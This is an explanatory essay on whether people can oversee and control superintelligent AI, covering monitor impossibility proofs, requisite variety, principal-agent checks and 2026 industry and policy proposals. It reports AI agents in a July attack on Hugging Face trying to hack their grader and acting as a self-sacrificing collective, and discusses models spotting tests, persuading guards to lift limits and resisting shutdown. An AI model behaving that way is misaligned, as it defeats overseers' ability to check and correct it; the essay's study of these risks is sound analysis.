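The proof that no perfect monitor can exist does not depend on intelligence. The program in the proof is short and simple, and even an overseer far more intelligent than the machine could not be a perfect monitor. The result applies equally to the apps on a phone, which people can control, so it does not show that people cannot control a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people run billions of programs without a guarantee and are right to feel safe for practical purposes. They doubt that anyone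 could feel the same about a superintelligence, but the theorem does not support this doubt.

A question without a general answer may still have answers in particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", the simple programs of a given size that write the most symbols before they stop. No general method can identify them. As of 2016, the best program known with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could be sure it held the record, because about 40 others seemed to run forever but hadn't been proved to. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the record. The proof came 35 years after the record program was discovered, even though programs of this size fit on one line, so particular cases can also be hard to settle.

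Designers can get around the theorem by refusing to run any program they cannot prove safe. This also blocks some harmless programs, which the definition of perfect containment forbids but an overseer may accept. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI at all, concedes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

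Refusing to run any program that can't be proven safe could mean giving up much of what people want from superintelligent machines. Alfonseca and colleagues note that formal proofs of safety exist only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as programs that schedule trains. People want superintelligent machines to work on problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, and a machine working on these would take in information about the whole world and act on it. Nobody knows how to define "harmless" formally for such a machine, let alone prove that the machine is harmless.

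An easier option is to prove properties only of the device that stands between the AI and the world. Suppose an AI sets the dose on a hospital pump, and a small program caps the dose at 10 millilitres an hour. Engineers can prove that the pump will never exceed the cap without knowing anything about the AI. But a patient who needs 12 millilitres an hour will not get it, and the cap will not protect a child for whom 9 is dangerous. Similarly, a gate that passed only proofs accepted by the proof checker Lean would let an AI do mathematics but block its medical advice. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless". A gate that passes only a narrow kind of answer is possible and useful, but people have to decide for each kind whether they can check it.

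### Requisite variety

Ashby, who had argued that a machine could outplay its designer, also described a limit on what a controller can do. Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety • Selection 12* reprints the game he used to introduce this limit in 1956. Two players, D and R, share a table. D picks a row, then R sees the choice and picks a column. The entry where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is an *a*. D stands for the disturbances that upset a system, and R for the regulator meant to keep it steady.

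For example, suppose D sets the hand of a dial to any of 12 hours. R may leave it alone, turn it back one hour or turn it back two. The best R can do is this:

| D sets the hand to | R's responses, in order | The hand ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 or 5 | leave it, back one, back two | 3 |
| 6, 7 or 8 | leave it, back one, back two | 6 |
| 9, 10 or 11 | leave it, back one, back two | 9 |
| 12, 1 or 2 | leave it, back one, back two | 12 |

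Four possible outcomes remain, and no strategy leaves fewer. Each response moves only one starting hour to any given final hour, so three responses can bring at most three starting hours together. In general,

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

which gives 12/3 = 4 here. In bits, it is log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2, and two bits are enough to distinguish four outcomes. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. To make the hand always end at 12, R would need 12 different responses. R would also need to see the dial, since a player who always gives the same response leaves all 12 outcomes possible.

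Applied to AI, the argument is that a superintelligent system could act in far more ways than its overseers could respond to, so they could not keep the results stable.

The law applies only when, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Turning the clock hand back by an hour meets this condition. A reset button that sends the hand to 12 from any position does not, so a player with that button needs no other response. An off switch is supposed to work like a reset button, which is why one person can stop a whole factory with one lever. It works this way only if the machine cannot disable the switch and people can manage with the machine off. A hospital that relies on an AI system to run its wards might not be able to manage without it.

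The law also concerns the number of responses, not the intelligence behind them. A list of 12 instructions, one for each hour, is enough to control the dial perfectly, while even a genius limited to three responses would fail. Overseers can therefore improve control by adding responses or reducing disturbances. If a pin limits D to setting the hand at 12, 1 or 2, three responses are enough to return it to 12 every time. Likewise, overseers have fewer situations to deal with if an AI agent has no internet access and cannot spend money or change its own code. The outcomes also don't all have to be the same. If the hand can safely point to 3, 6, 9 or 12, R has already succeeded.

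Intelligence matters indirectly. A regulator can prepare responses only to disturbances it has identified, and a more capable system may find some that nobody anticipated. Removing the system's internet access also helps against unanticipated disturbances, as long as the system has no other way to get online.

### Unpredictability

In the 1960s an editor turned down an idea from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge for a story about a superhumanly intelligent person, saying that nobody could write it. In 1993 Vinge argued that a world containing superhuman minds would be equally hard to foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made the same point with chess. If someone could predict every move of a champion program, they could play those moves and be just as good. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* turns this into a proof by contradiction.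 If people could foresee all the decisions of a system more intelligent than they are, they could make the same decisions, so the system would not be more intelligent. If we add the premise that people cannot control what they cannot predict, it follows that they cannot control such a system.

Yampolskiy's proof applies to people working unaided. A beginner can often predict a chess program's next move exactly by running a second copy of the program on the same settings. Developers can similarly find out what a model would do in a situation by simulating that situation. The simulation has to be convincing, however, which is harder to achieve as models get better at recognising tests.

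The added premise is more doubtful. A beginner facing a champion program cannot predict its next move but knows who will win, and Yudkowsky himself has stressed that people can be surer of the result than of the moves. Predicting the result depends on knowing what the program is trying to do. If a very capable system had an aim that its users did not share, the same reasoning implies that it would achieve that aim at their expense. Foreseeing the outcome helps people stay in control only if they can also act on what they foresee, or if the system is aligned.

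People can also restrict outcomes without predicting anything. A chess program, however strong, can't move a rook diagonally, because the game software rejects the move. A weaker player can also ask for a handicap. An ordinary club player would usually beat a strong program that starts without its queen and both rooks. But a handicap that was once large enough may become too small. Leela Queen Odds, a version of the program Leela trained to play without its queen, has beaten grandmasters in fast games.

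The software around an AI agent is also much less dependable than the rules of chess. Programmers can list every legal chess move, but engineers building a sealed test environment can block only the exits they know about. Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that during the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also tried to hack into the program that was grading them. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, but OpenAI doesn't dispute that its agents carried out the attack. *On Controllability of AI* cites a general view among researchers that people cannot confine a powerful AI system for long.

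None of these arguments proves that control requires equal intelligence. They do support a more practical worry, which people have long had about one another, that a more capable party will be better at finding the gaps in its restrictions.

### Directing people who know more

A company's board usually knows less about the business than the chief executive does. It pays the executive partly in shares, hires outside auditors, reserves some decisions for itself and can dismiss the executive. A judge with no medical training can decide whether a surgeon was negligent after hearing experts for both sides, who have reason to expose weaknesses in each other's evidence. The surgeon's patient agreed to only one operation, could have sought a second opinion first, and can sue. Economists call the difficulty of overseeing someone who knows more than you do a principal–agent problem, and Alfonseca and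 colleagues note that Bostrom describes controlling a superintelligence in the same way.

These arrangements can work even if the person in charge almost never notices cheating. If an expert gains *G* by cheating, and has a chance *p* of losing *L* by being caught, cheating does not pay on average when

*p* × *L* > *G*

Suppose a surgeon could earn an extra £5,000 by recommending an unnecessary operation, and that only one such case in 50 comes to light. Honesty is the better bet if getting caught would cost the surgeon more than £250,000, and losing the right to practise costs much more than that. The patient is therefore fairly safe even without being able to judge the advice.

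Human institutions are good evidence that a large gap in knowledge does not rule out control, but weaker evidence about a large gap in intelligence. A surgeon knows more about surgery than the patient does, but is not also better at law, finance and persuasion, and the patient can get help from lawyers and other doctors who are as clever as the surgeon. If an AI system outperformed everyone at everything, people could get equally able help only from other AI systems. Most current AI systems are more like the surgeon, highly skilled at some tasks and much less skilled at others.

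Speed is another difference. Boards meet a few times a year and lawsuits take years, while agents in the July attack carried out thousands of actions in days. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Human institutions can be too slow even when no AI is involved. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors when customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023. The bank failed the next day. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

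Copying makes dismissal and second opinions weaker checks on AI experts than on human ones. Dismissing a dishonest surgeon solves a hospital's problem, but if a model is dishonest, so are the thousand other copies of it working there. Two doctors who trained in different places may catch each other's mistakes, but rival AI experts are likely to share blind spots, especially if they are copies of one model.

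The penalty is the hardest part of the arrangement to reproduce. A surgeon fears losing income, reputation and perhaps liberty, but nobody knows what, if anything, an AI system would count as a loss. The threat of shutdown matters only to a system with aims beyond its present task, and such a system would also have a reason to resist being shut down. Amodei says the agents in the July attack acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group's success. If that is right, punishing individual agents would not have deterred them.

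Courts can penalise the companies instead. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, in a passage that thezvi quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Both think liability is not enough by itself. One reason is that a company can lose only what it owns. If an accident would do $2 trillion of damage and the company is worth $500 billion, a lawsuit could recover at most a quarter of the damage, so the company has too little reason to prevent it.

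Some of the differences favour the overseers. Unlike an employer vetting a job applicant, developers can put a model through the same temptation 10,000 times with small variations, examine what goes on inside it, and erase its memory between attempts. They can also deny it privileges that no employee would do without, such as private conversations with colleagues.

### What to do if oversight falls behind

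People who disagree about how far AI will surpass its designers also disagree about what to do if oversight cannot keep up. Their proposals range from restricting what AI systems may do to banning the most capable ones. The details of two of the most prominent proposals changed in November 2026.

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people should worry about how much power an AI system has, not how intelligent it is, and they would restrict that power. They expect companies to adopt AI over decades, and more and more human work to consist of controlling it. They would use methods familiar from other dangerous technologies, such as audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system automatically, and giving each system only the access its task requires. They would also make society better able to withstand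 failures. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because this would create single points of failure.

Their argument relies on a forecast that AI will not do much better than teams of trained people with good tools at tasks such as predicting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If that forecast is wrong, a system might persuade the people who guard its restrictions to lift them.

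*The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, asserts that if researchers built superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues that nothing limits AI to human-level ability, since computers are faster than brains, have larger memories and are easier to expand and redesign. It expects a superintelligence to pursue goals, most likely the wrong ones. The institute has called for an international agreement to halt the development of such systems.

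One piece of evidence for this view is that AI systems have sometimes passed the human level very quickly. AlphaGo Zero, for example, took three days to become better at Go than any person. This is weak evidence about tasks that lack exact rules, a clear winner and a simulator that takes little compute to run, and taking power from people would probably be such a task. The institute might reply that a system only has to succeed once, and that people would not know beforehand which system could.

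In September 2026, Amodei called on companies to limit how fast they make their models more capable, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He said AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one in the July attack might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to be worth studying for these dangers, but that an extra year or two would be useful now because current models are worth studying. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks, followed by agreements between companies and then between countries.

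*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlines a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the law could make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and it would let the government block models it considers unsafe. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

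Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has gone further in principle. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that he wrote in early November that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this should ultimately constrain progress. Two weeks later he told the New York Times that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" and could happen by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become "relative to people".

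Their reason is that systems "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control," as Altman wrote in the post that accompanied the article. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the post in full. OpenAI thinks this could happen even with a perfectly aligned system. That fits the case of the loyal adviser whose master can find no fault with any advice and so follows all of it. Altman does not think people have to be as intelligent as the machine, since he would raise the limit as safety measures improve and people become more capable. In effect, he accepts a wider capability gap as people's methods of control get better.

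The proposals depend on different things going right:

| Who | Response if oversight falls behind | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Restrict what AI systems may do | The restrictions hold against a capable system |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Stop | Every country that could build such systems agrees and complies |
| Amodei | Slow down, and stop if building safely seems impossible | The company notices in time that it has become impossible |
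| OpenAI | Hold models at a limit until safeguards catch up | Someone can measure how capable a model is relative to people |

OpenAI's preferred measure of capability is perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −log *p* over a human text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is convenient because developers already calculate it and it changes smoothly from one model to the next. But it is a poor way to compare models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next token than even small language models, so by this measure AI surpassed its designers years ago. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a harness adds, and a harness greatly improved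 GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3.

Amodei's promise to stop has a similar weakness, because Anthropic would need good oversight to discover that its oversight was failing. The blogger thezvi complains that Amodei explains neither why he believes AI can be safe nor how he would find out if he were wrong. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects to how little the company has offered so far. For 14 days after training a model more capable than any before, Anthropic will not use it for research on improving later ones. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and writes that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when he ought to stop the car. Anthropic has also made a more substantial concession by delaying the first stage of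 training its next model by at least six weeks. Whether either delay is long enough depends on what the researchers find out in that time, which nobody can know in advance.

The companies also intend to rely on AI overseers. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against badly built ones. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive and had the engineers use AI models to secure its systems. No human board can match the speed of the systems it watches, but AI overseers can. They cannot provide certainty, because Turing's theorem applies to them too. People still have to decide whether to trust them. Brockman warns that monitoring models' written reasoning, one current method, may become less effective. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which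 forecasts AI development, says in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that the industry expects to work out how to control superintelligence "on the fly".

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, which Casar describes as AI "too powerful for humans to control". Such a law would need a test for uncontrollable systems that courts could apply before anyone had built one. Others think a ban is premature. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News in September that current systems are nowhere near matching people's general capabilities. Kokotajlo argues that even if companies managed to build obedient superintelligences, a handful of people would command them, and everyone else would have no more control than before.

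Slowing down and stopping both require companies to trust that their competitors are doing the same. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its September pause hurt its competitive position. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a worldwide slowdown. Inspectors could find the largest data centres fairly easily because they use so much electricity, but would have more trouble finding out what the computers inside were doing. Evaluators working inside the companies could find out, but according to thezvi, the companies have so far not given them all the access promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.
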